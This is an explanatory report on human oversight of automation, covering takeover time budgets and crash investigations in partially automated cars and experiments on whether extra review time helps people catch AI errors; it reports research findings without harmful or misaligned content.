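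The team found the best results with takeover buffers of about five to six seconds. But every takeover had a seven-second budget, so only drivers who responded within one or two seconds had a buffer that long. People who respond that quickly may be more alert or skilful than others, and may drive better for that reason. The finding therefore does not prove that giving a slow driver a longer buffer would have the same result. The participants also reported how much more or less time they would have liked, and the buffer they preferred stayed fairly stable across traffic conditions and tasks. This gives some support to a standard buffer, though it is based on what people think they would prefer.

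Both the review and the experiment propose an adaptive time budget. The car would predict how long this driver will take in this traffic, add a buffer, partly to absorb errors in the prediction, and issue the request that far in advance. Sensors in the steering wheel and pedals can detect whether the driver is physically ready, and a camera can track the driver's eyes. But the car can lengthen the budget only if it identifies the need for a takeover early enough. It can identify a motorway exit on its route many kilometres ahead, but a crashed car hidden behind a lorry may not be detectable from 333 metres away, the distance travelled in ten seconds at 120 km/h.

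### Can a driver have too much time?

Liang and colleagues describe the effect of the time budget as an inverted U. Takeovers go badly when the budget is shorter than the driver needs, improve as it grows, and gradually get worse once it is needlessly long. Liang and colleagues drew this curve as a qualitative synthesis of the studies they reviewed, without fitting it to data, and they call for experiments to measure it with budgets ranging from very short to excessive.

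They propose several reasons for the decline. At 120 km/h, a request 18 seconds ahead comes 600 metres before the obstacle, so a driver may look up, see an open road and ignore the request as a false alarm. Drivers who always have plenty of time may also become less alert and start to rely on the car. Liang and colleagues cite a study in which drivers did best with a seven-second interval and paid more attention to their other task when they had nine seconds. Early requests also make automation less useful, because people spend more of the journey driving.

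Liang and colleagues measure outcomes by comfort and satisfaction as well as safety. They expect outcomes to decline only moderately after the peak, because they think safety and driving quality will stay high while the takeover becomes inefficient and irritating. By their account, a long time budget is mainly inconvenient. It could also make takeovers less safe if drivers ignore requests or stop paying attention, but that is harder to test.

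#### Budgets of up to a minute

Wan and Wu (2018), in *The Effects of Lead Time of Take-Over Request and Nondriving Tasks*, tested time budgets of 3, 6, 10, 15, 30 and 60 seconds, a much wider range than usual. Before the request, participants in the simulator did tasks such as reading, typing, watching a video or napping. According to Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, the probability of a crash fell as the budget grew and settled near zero above ten seconds. It did not rise again at 30 or 60 seconds, so the reduction in crashes seems to level off with more time rather than follow an inverted U. Wan and Wu considered ten seconds acceptable because they wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe.

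Few other experiments can confirm this pattern because few report crashes. Soares and colleagues reviewed 36 simulator studies and found crash figures in only eight, four of which recorded no crashes. Wan and Wu used a basic simulator, with a gaming wheel and ordinary monitors. People may behave differently when a crash could hurt them.

In *An evaluation of inclusive dialogue-based interfaces for the takeover of control* (2018), Politis, Langdon and colleagues studied a takeover with almost no urgency. They compared a countdown timer with interfaces that asked drivers questions about the driving situation or had them repeat information about it. With a 60-second countdown, drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3. If their times were log-normal, about one driver in twenty took longer than 37 seconds, at which point 23 seconds remained. Participants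 of widely varying ages accepted the countdown more readily than the questions. The experiment shows that people will tolerate a long budget if they can see how much of it remains, but not whether they would have preferred a shorter one. In another study that Liang and colleagues cite, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

Like the slowest times in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, these times show how long people take when they aren't hurried. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites a finding that median takeover times are 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer when drivers have no time pressure.

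#### An early request on a test track

The experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues is the strongest evidence here that an earlier request can help in a real car. They analysed results from 48 of the Volvo employees they recruited. In their "Wizard of Oz" setup, a person in the back seat drove the car with a steering wheel and pedals that the participants could not see. After half an hour, the vehicle ahead swerved aside and revealed a stationary balloon car about three seconds away. One group had received a takeover request 18 seconds before reaching the balloon car, and another nine seconds before. A third group drove with adaptive cruise control, so they were already steering.

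Nobody crashed. The drivers given 18 seconds braked earliest, some of them before the vehicle ahead had moved aside. The layout of the track probably helped them. The balloon car came into view over a crest about 11 seconds before drivers reached it, then disappeared behind the vehicle ahead at about eight seconds. Drivers who got the early request could be back in control and looking at the road by then. Those who got the late request had only about a second before the balloon car disappeared.

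In both conditions, the drivers took about the same time to look up, put their other task aside, grip the wheel and switch off the automation. In the simulator studies, by contrast, people with longer budgets took over more slowly. The results differ possibly because the dashboard here showed both groups the same six-second countdown for switching off the automation, however far away the obstacle was. If so, designers can set one short deadline for taking control and still leave a long buffer before the hazard.

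The timing of the request relative to the hazard also matters. In most simulator studies, the request comes as the hazard appears, so drivers have to take the wheel and decide what to do at the same time. Pipkorn and colleagues issued it earlier, and by the time the vehicle ahead swerved, the drivers were as ready as those who had been steering all along. The group with nine seconds still responded slightly later than the cruise-control group, but the difference was small compared with the effects in Gold's simulator.

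None of these experiments can settle whether drivers would learn to ignore early requests. Participants are there to respond to requests, and they receive only a few in a session. A car owner might receive hundreds over several years, many for problems that disappear before the car reaches them. For such an owner, the decline in safety at the upper end of the inverted U could be real even though simulator crashes stay near zero.

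### What the car does if nobody responds

In many experiments the automation does nothing to avoid the obstacle, so a driver who doesn't respond will crash when the time budget runs out. UN Regulation 157 requires more of Level 3 cars with Automated Lane Keeping Systems, which drive the car within its lane on motorway-like roads. The regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h when it took effect in 2021, and an amendment agreed in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

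The regulation's term for a takeover request is a "transition demand". The system must keep driving after it issues one, and must make the warning more insistent within four seconds if the driver does not react. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre. It slows down in its lane with its hazard lights on, normally to a standstill, and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It must wait at least ten seconds after the transition demand starts before beginning this manoeuvre, but may begin at once if the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

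For predictable events, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the transition demand early enough to stop beforehand if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 while braking to a stop at 4 m/s², so it would have to issue the demand more than half a kilometre ahead. At 60 km/h, it would need about 200 metres. For unexpected events, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, and if a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve on its own.

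The ten seconds are therefore a minimum wait before the car starts to stop, and the regulation does not promise drivers ten seconds before every hazard. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten seconds to resume control, according to a 2025 paper by Liang and colleagues. That is close to the point at which crashes became rare in Wan and Wu's simulator, but only about half the average time drivers took when Politis and colleagues gave them a minute. A driver who takes their time could find the car already slowing down. Stopping reduces the risk from an unresponsive driver but does not remove it, because a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

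## Why do drivers crash when the hazard was visible for seconds?

Many drivers who crash while supervising partial automation had enough time to avoid the crash. Some had stopped watching the road, and others were looking at the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. American crash records show roughly how much time such drivers had, and experiments help explain why they didn't act in time.

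### What the Autopilot investigation found

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results of an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes between early 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It excluded 489 of them because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise irrelevant.

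NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), a summary from the same day, sorts the remaining 467 crashes into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. The frontal crashes killed 14 people.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators had enough data to measure how long before impact the hazard would have come into an engaged driver's view. The last column of the table adds a rough calculation for a car travelling at 108 km/h towards a stationary hazard. Braking hard to a stop uses about 2.1 seconds of the visible time, and the driver has the rest to respond.

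| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share | Time left to respond at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 | 17% | At least 7.9 s |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 | 37% | 2.9 to 7.9 s |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 | 39% | Up to 2.9 s |
| Under 2 s | 8 | 7% | None |

The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes. NHTSA argues that even when the hazard was visible only briefly, an attentive driver could have made the impact less severe.

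The investigators also established how drivers responded in 135 incidents. In 82 percent of them, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and in 78 percent the driver steered that late or not at all. So in at least 60 percent, the driver neither braked nor steered until the last second, if at all. In a fatal crash at Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Tesla travelling at highway speed hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. After inspecting the car and the site, the investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time.

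These times are long compared with those in takeover experiments, where drivers needed 2.72 seconds on average. Under the rough log-normal calculation used earlier, more than a third of such drivers would respond too late to stop for a hazard visible for exactly five seconds, but fewer than one in a hundred would for a hazard visible for ten. Being a little slower than average therefore doesn't explain why a driver does nothing for ten seconds.

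The 40 crashes in which the hazard was visible for five to ten seconds are harder to interpret. A hazard can be visible before anyone could recognise it as one. For example, a lorry waiting at a junction looks harmless until it pulls out. Some of these drivers may have had less usable time than the table suggests.

### What crashes alone cannot show

The analysis does not measure how often drivers fail to step in. Suppose 1,000 drivers came upon a stopped vehicle that Autopilot had missed, and 990 of them braked in time. Only the other ten would appear in the crash files, and nearly all of them would have braked late or not at all. If 500 had failed to brake in time, there would be more files, but the percentage who braked late or not at all might be much the same. Drivers also crash through inattention in cars without automation, and the analysis has no matched group of manual crashes for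 comparison.

The investigation cannot provide a reliable crash rate either. Tesla receives automatic data mostly from crashes in which an airbag or similar safety device fires, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. Data can also fail to arrive if there is no mobile signal or the crash damages the antenna.

In some crashes of cars with automation, the driver is intervening rather than passively supervising. In July 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reported one such case. The NTSB is the American agency that investigates transport accidents, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's more capable system, which also drives on city streets.

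The Autopilot files support the narrower conclusion that many of the drivers who crashed had time to react but did not use it. This happened often enough, across all of Tesla's models and hardware versions, for the regulator to look for a cause in the design of the car.

### Tesla's recall and the later inquiries

Tesla maintained that Autopilot is a Level 2 system and that the driver must supervise it directly. In December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, it nevertheless recalled all its models with any version of Autopilot, about two million cars (recall 23V838). According to NHTSA's summary of the filing, Tesla accepted that the system's controls might not be prominent or broad enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The remedy was meant to make warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which functions were on.

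Both sides spoke of misuse, but NHTSA called it foreseeable and attributed it to weak checks on the driver in a system that did much of the driving and was easy to switch on. A comparison with other makers' Level 2 systems supported this view. In the other cars NHTSA tested, lane centring paused when the driver nudged the wheel, then resumed by itself. Autopilot resisted the nudge and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering. NHTSA also objected to the name because it suggests that the driver is not in control. When it closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked.

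Later inquiries have concerned FSD, which Tesla also describes as a Level 2 system that needs a fully attentive driver. In these cases, the problem may be that drivers had too little time to react. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened an inquiry into 58 reported incidents, 14 of them crashes, in which cars ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes, among other violations. Some cars appear to have stopped at a red light and then driven into the junction. In some of the lane changes, the driver seems to have had little notice or opportunity to intervene, and the regulator opened the inquiry partly to find out whether drivers had enough time. Most of the reports come from owners' complaints.

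A second inquiry deals with glare, fog and dust, which can impair the cameras that FSD relies on. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its view had deteriorated or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, an update to the detection system might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has since widened the inquiry to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

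In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to Tesla that the drivers in these crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that it was up to them to intervene. The letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asks how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and FSD switching itself off. With those intervals, one could calculate how much of the time budget the car uses before alerting the driver.

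### No signal to begin

A Level 2 driver may get no takeover request from which to time the response. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, distinguish responses that the car prompts from those the driver must start unprompted, and note that most of the evidence on critical situations comes from prompted responses.

Without a prompt, a driver has to judge whether the car will brake on its own, which is difficult. The car has slowed for other vehicles many times, and it may be about to slow for this one. Until it brakes, a car that will brake late behaves the same as one that won't brake at all. The natural way to find out is to wait, but waiting uses up time the driver needs to brake. With a stationary obstacle five seconds away at 108 km/h, a driver who waits two seconds to see what the car does has less than one second left to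 start braking hard.

Drivers can also be wrong about whether the automation is on. NHTSA examined in detail 55 crashes in which the driver appeared to have accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering by pushing too hard on the wheel. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept moving at speed with nobody steering it. In 43 of these cases, the car crashed less than five seconds later. NHTSA blames the combination of disengaged drivers and the system's design.

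### Attention fades during the drive

People who watch for rare signals tend to miss more of them over time, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether this also happens to people supervising an automated car. In their study, 22 young adults sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched the vehicles waiting at junctions. Most had stopped at a safe distance, but some posed a danger the automation could not detect, and participants had to press a button when they saw one of these.

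Participants detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. They also reacted more slowly and found the task difficult and stressful. Greenlee concludes that it is untenable to expect reliable, attentive oversight from a human driver.

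Rice University's *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a larger experiment by the same researchers, with 60 drivers. Most of the decline in detection came early, between the first ten minutes and the second. Participants also did worse when vehicles appeared more often or on an unpredictable side of the road, which the researchers take as a sign that monitoring overloads people.

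In *Underload on the Road*, McWilliams and Ward (2021) emphasise the opposite problem. They argue that partial automation on a motorway can weaken drivers' vigilance by giving them very little to do. The disagreement matters in practice because an overloaded driver needs less to monitor, while a bored one may need more to do.

The simulated task was more like working on an inspection line than driving on a motorway. In the larger experiment, a vehicle appeared every two or four seconds and stayed visible for a third of a second, and about one in 19 was dangerous. An owner may drive for weeks before meeting a hazard that the car misses, and that hazard may be visible for five seconds or more. The result shows that attention can fade within minutes, but the 30 percent figure should not be applied to real hazards.

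In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan on real roads, both manually and with Level 2 automation, while responding to a separate detection task. Performance on the task declined over time, and declined more with automation. The task measured responses to a test signal rather than to traffic. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* tested responses to pedestrians and other hazards in a simulator. People supervising automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than manual drivers and came closer to a collision.

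### Looking at the obstacle and still hitting it

Some drivers see the obstacle and do nothing, which fading attention can't explain. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues studied this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) with 106 drivers, all Volvo employees, on a Swedish test track. Each driver supervised a car that drove almost flawlessly behind another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After half an hour, the vehicle ahead swerved aside and revealed a balloon car or a full rubbish bag in the lane.

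The team ran three experiments. In the first, 30 people got brief instructions and no reminders to pay attention, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Only six steered, and one was asleep. In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning, so the drivers had to act. Sixteen had read a manual that described the car's limits and their responsibility. The other 60 had half an hour of training, including a video about obstacles that the car would not detect. Both groups got reminders if they looked away too long.

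Of these 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) crashed with their eyes on the object. Victor and colleagues attribute these crashes to an expectation mismatch, meaning that the drivers saw the threat but wrongly predicted how the car would respond.

Pipkorn and colleagues went back to the recordings of the same 76 people to time their responses. The object first came into view about 11 seconds before the drivers would reach it, disappeared behind the other vehicle at about eight seconds and reappeared at about three. The 55 drivers who avoided it all steered, and a few also braked. All 55 had their hands on the wheel and were steering at least a second before they reached the object. Among the 21 who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel, about half never started to steer and nobody braked.

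After the drive, participants rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation. The 46 people who reported high trust had all 21 crashes, and the 26 who reported low trust had none. Both groups first showed surprise about seven and a half seconds before reaching the object, but the median low-trust driver began to steer 1.91 seconds before it and the median high-trust driver only 1.10 seconds before. The high-trust drivers seem to have waited longer for the car to act. Because participants already knew whether they had crashed, the outcome may have affected their ratings, and Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and crashing as an association.

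Nearly all the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although their instructions had told them otherwise. Half an hour of smooth driving had apparently influenced them more than the instructions. Seeing the car make a mistake did not always correct the expectation. In the second experiment, the car drifted out of its lane halfway through the drive, and six of the 16 drivers let it drift. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag.

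The share of drivers who crashed is not a measure of risk on public roads, because there was no other traffic, researchers were in the car, and some participants said that hitting the object would probably have been harmless. Inattention also contributed, since most of those who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half hour.

In the later test-track experiment with takeover requests, described above, the balloon car appeared at about the same distances and nobody crashed. The two experiments differed in other ways, including what the drivers were told about their car. But the contrast suggests that a takeover request both warns drivers of a hazard and removes any doubt about who has to act.

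### What attention monitoring changes

The Swedish experiments tested reminders to look at the road and, for some drivers, to keep their hands on the wheel. A researcher watched a video of the driver's face and triggered a message after long or repeated glances away from the road. If the driver ignored it, the car added a sound or a more urgent message, and in one experiment it also slowed gently.

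The reminders kept drivers looking at the road. In the first experiment, which had none, 11 of 30 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds at least once, and the longest glance lasted almost 40 seconds. In the second, which had reminders and fuller instructions, none of the 16 drivers looked away that long. Drivers in the two experiments with reminders had their eyes on the road 93 percent of the time shortly before the obstacle appeared, compared with 76 percent in the first experiment, but 28 percent of them still crashed.

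Requiring hands on the wheel did not help either. In the third experiment, 9 of the 30 people who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who did not have to, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two groups' steering times did not differ significantly. Pipkorn and colleagues note that the requirement could be more useful when a car suddenly steers the wrong way, because a driver holding the wheel may resist by reflex. They also cite an experiment in which drivers responded better to an unannounced lane drift when the car required hands on the wheel after they had ignored reminders to look at the road.

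A driver can pass a check for hands on the wheel while thinking about something else. The Autopilot crashes show this weakness outside the laboratory too. NHTSA found that the drivers had met Tesla's pre-recall criteria for engagement and crashed anyway.

Warnings also have to come early enough to prevent a crash. Pipkorn and colleagues describe 2017 European rules that required a car to show a warning once the driver's hands had been off the wheel for 15 seconds and add a sound at 30 seconds. In 90 of the 109 Autopilot crashes with measured visibility, the hazard was in view for less than ten seconds. A driver who let go of the wheel just as such a hazard appeared would have crashed before the first warning. The experimental reminders came much sooner, in some cases after a glance of 3.4 seconds.

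The last step in many systems is to switch the automation off. One driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* sometimes forgot to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, and the car would beep and then "kick you out". The threat of losing the automation may well keep people attentive, but when it doesn't, the car hands control to someone it has just classified as inattentive. Another driver found it hard to show that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off, so attention checks could contribute to the accidental overrides in the regulator's files.

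### A window that is too short and a window that nobody uses

A person may fail to intervene because there is too little time for anyone to act, or because they do not use the time they have. One way to tell is to ask whether an attentive person who knew that the automation would not act could have prevented the harm. Such a person might be unable to prevent a crash when FSD swerves into an oncoming lane at the last moment. They probably also could not have prevented many of the crashes on slippery roads, where the car left its lane almost as soon as it lost grip. They very likely could have prevented most of the 19 Autopilot crashes in which the hazard was visible for ten seconds or more.

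Drivers who have enough time to respond can lose it by waiting for the car to act. On the Swedish track, the window was long enough for 55 drivers, but some of the others waited for the car to steer until they had too little time left. Lack of time and misplaced reliance on the car can also occur together. In fog or glare, a driver may have little time to see the vehicle ahead and not know that the car's cameras have missed it.

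The two problems also have different remedies. If the person has too little time, they need an earlier warning, or the machine has to slow down or avoid the hazard itself. If they have enough time but don't use it, more time may not help unless something prompts them to act. Crashes became rare in Wan and Wu's simulator when drivers had more than ten seconds, but those drivers had received a takeover request. Many of the Autopilot drivers probably had no comparable signal, and they crashed despite having ten seconds.

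The same question applies to reviewing an AI system's output. A reviewer may have a whole day to stop a faulty change to a firm's billing software and still let it through, because they never open it or because they read it assuming the automated tests would have caught any mistake.

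## Does more time make people better at checking AI outputs?

In several experiments, people with more time rejected more of an AI system's wrong answers, but the gains were modest and their overall accuracy often hardly changed. Extra time seems to help most when people think before they see the AI's answer, or when they use the time to find information that the answer does not contain.

Slow review is most likely to work when the reviewer is not in a hurry. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example has only the billing software change to review and no other work waiting. She may still be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion without enough independent checking. A related problem is anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. If she reads the agent's summary first, her own judgement starts from that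 summary.

### Looking longer at the same answer

According to one theory of anchoring, people start from the answer in front of them and adjust away from it. Adjusting takes effort, so they stop once they reach an answer that seems plausible. If the theory is right, people with more time should adjust further.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 47 people recruited online. Participants predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts such as past failures and absences. After practising on 15 students and being told that the AI was 85 percent accurate, they judged 36 more with the AI's prediction in view. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight of these cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction to create an error that participants had a good chance of recognising. Participants rejected 48 percent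 of these planted errors with ten seconds and 67 percent with 25.

Judging by the accuracy figures, the AI also made mistakes of its own in about seven of the other 28 cases. But participants disagreed with only about a tenth of its predictions in those cases, however long they had. Extra time apparently helped them catch errors they already knew enough to recognise, but did little to help them catch others.

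A second experiment, with 479 people, compared the effect of time with the effect of seeing the AI's answer at all. This time the participants had three useful facts about each student that the AI lacked. The results below are for cases where the AI was wrong and its confidence was low.

| What participants saw | Time per student | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 25 s | 61.8% |
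| The AI's wrong prediction | 17.5 s | 36.4% |
| The AI's wrong prediction | 25 s | 37.5% |
| The AI's wrong prediction, marked "low confidence" | 25 s | 43.8% |

The extra seven and a half seconds raised accuracy by about one percentage point. People who never saw the wrong prediction scored 24 points higher than those who saw it and had the same amount of time. Labeling the prediction as doubtful seems to have helped more than the extra time, but every group that got the label also had the longer time, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Across all cases, every group was right about 61 or 62 percent of the time, including people who worked without the AI.

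### Why catching more errors may not raise accuracy

Rastogi and colleagues give a formula that helps explain these flat totals. For a yes-or-no decision:

accuracy = P(AI right) × P(person accepts, if AI right) + P(AI wrong) × P(person rejects, if AI wrong)

People who become more sceptical usually reject some good answers along with the bad ones. Suppose an AI is right three times out of four. At first, its user accepts 95 percent of the right answers and rejects 30 percent of the wrong ones, and so judges 79 percent of the answers correctly. With more time, the user rejects 45 percent of the wrong answers but accepts only 90 percent of the right ones, and still judges 79 percent correctly. If the AI were more reliable, the same drop in acceptance of right answers would reduce the user's accuracy more.

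*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern. In the study, 316 people solved logic puzzles, choosing medicines for sick aliens according to a set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, and otherwise a second-best or wrong one. Some participants saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle but could continue after it ended. The others saw no timer.

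Among people who saw the AI's recommendation right away, those without a timer spent 76 seconds on a puzzle and those with one spent 41. People with a timer followed 59 percent of the poor recommendations, compared with 41 percent for those without. But their accuracy scores were close, at 0.74 out of 1 with the timer and 0.77 without. The timer lowered scores much more among people who had no AI help, from 0.66 to 0.51. People in a hurry may follow the AI because doing so is a reasonable way to save time when it is usually right.

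An earlier experiment by the same team suggests that people do not always use extra time. The 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Once they had worked under time pressure, they kept much the same pace in the blocks without a timer. The engineer may likewise keep skimming changes when she has more time, because she learned to skim during a busy month.

### Thinking before the answer appears

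In most of these cases, participants could already see the AI's answer during their extra time. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", designs that push people to think for themselves while they decide. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

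Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, decide on their own answer first, or click a button if they wanted to see it. When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64 percent of the time and found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time. People in the forcing designs followed it 48 percent of the time and found the right ingredient 27 percent of the time. People with no AI found the right ingredient in 49 percent of these cases, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestion.

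Overall accuracy in finding the ingredient was almost the same, at 56 percent with immediate suggestions and 57 percent with forcing. By a rough calculation from these figures, people in the forcing designs did about five points worse when the AI was right, which cancelled most of their gain when it was wrong. This matches the trade-off in the formula.

The table sets these results beside the earlier ones. In the rows for the puzzles, "wrong advice" includes second-best recommendations.

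| Experiment | What changed | Followed wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues, planted errors | From 10 s to 25 s | 52% to 33% | Not reported by time limit |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice at once | From 41 s with a timer to 76 s without | 59% to 41% | 0.74 to 0.77 |
| Swaroop and colleagues, own answer first | From 55 s with a timer to 79 s without | 44% to 36% | 0.76 to 0.79 |
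| Buçinca and colleagues | From immediate advice to a forcing design | 64% to 48% | 56% to 57% |

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs. Waiting 30 seconds worked about as well as having to answer first, so the benefit may have come from the thinking rather than the delay. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking the most. Participants also handled the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for firms that let reviewers choose their own tools.

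Swaroop and colleagues also found that some people consistently follow bad advice more than others do. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, these people scored 55 percent when they saw the recommendation first and 70 percent when they had to answer first. The others did about equally well either way, so making them answer first mainly slowed them down.

#### A deliberately slow algorithm

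Waiting for an AI's output may also change how people judge the AI. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) varied only how quickly an algorithm responded during simple visual recognition tasks. When it responded more slowly, participants followed a good algorithm more and a bad one somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about the task and to compare the algorithm's way of estimating with their own.

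Other experiments measured people's impressions of slow answers. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić and colleagues, 2020) found that people trust an algorithm less when it responds slowly. The paper's explanation is that people think prediction is hard for humans and easy for algorithms, so they take slowness as a sign of care in a person but not in an algorithm. In the more recent *Worth the Wait?* (2026), however, participants waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a chatbot's answer to begin, and those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than the others did. The delay did not change how participants interacted with the chatbot.

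The results may differ because people have come to expect chatbots to "think". Either way, a delay can change how good an answer seems without changing its quality. A pause that makes a wrong answer look well considered could weaken the scrutiny it was meant to encourage. Park's results are more relevant to oversight because the study measured whether people followed good and bad algorithms differently.

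### Experts and language models

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images. They first worked alone and then, two weeks later, judged the same images again with an AI's estimates. In each round, they had a time limit for half of the images.

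The AI improved the experts' performance overall. But experts who had been right on their own switched to a wrong answer when the AI's estimate was wrong at a rate of about 7 percent, within the range of 6 to 11 percent found in other medical fields. Some of these switches might have happened without the AI, since an expert can judge the same image differently two weeks later. Time pressure did not make the switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

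Researchers often measure this kind of influence as the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40 percent, sees an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 50, the weight is 0.5. A high weight is not necessarily an error, because moving halfway can be sensible when the advice is good and independent. In a related analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own earlier one, and that they relied on the AI more under time pressure than without it. More experienced experts relied on it less.

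Earlier research on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less, probably because they stuck with the answer they already had. Having less time can therefore make people more likely to keep whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own.

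Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, produce long answers that take minutes to check. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents that varied in relevance and trustworthiness and partly contradicted each other. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying a decision about a civic issue. Some could use an LLM throughout, some only in the first third of the time, some only in the last third, and some not at all.

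People who had the LLM from the start wrote better essays than people who began on their own when they had ten minutes, but worse ones when they had 30. The extra 20 minutes substantially improved both the essays and the memory of the documents among those who began alone, but did little for those who had the LLM from the start. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed, so they probably did not notice the effect.

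This evidence about review is indirect because the participants were writing with an LLM rather than approving its finished work. They had source documents to consult and far more time than people in the other experiments, but more time brought little benefit to participants who had started with the LLM's help.

Reviewers can also spend their time on the AI's arguments instead of the facts. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions with and without LLM-written explanations. People followed the AI more when they had an explanation, and much of the increase came when the AI was wrong. Those who got the most persuasive explanations took much longer to decide, but accuracy did not meaningfully change. Review time is therefore a poor measure of how well someone checked an output.

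### The case for slow review

A defender of slow review could reply that most of these experiments left out its main advantages. Participants had seconds or minutes, could usually consult only what was on the screen, and had to give an answer. A reviewer with a day can gather more evidence, which a driver with three seconds before a collision cannot do. The engineer can run the new billing code on last month's invoices and compare the totals with what customers paid. She can also ask the colleague who wrote the old version why it rounds amounts a certain way, or look up the tax rule that the agent cited.

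She can also leave the change until the next morning. After a night's sleep, her first impression might influence her less, though none of these experiments tested that.

Using separate checks can catch more faults than using one. If careful reading finds half of the faults in a change, and a trial on old invoices finds half of those that remain, the two find three quarters. The gain is smaller if the checks tend to miss the same faults. If the agent misunderstood the tax rule and also wrote the tests, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding. Similarly, a colleague who hears that the engineer is ready to approve the change may be biased toward approving it.

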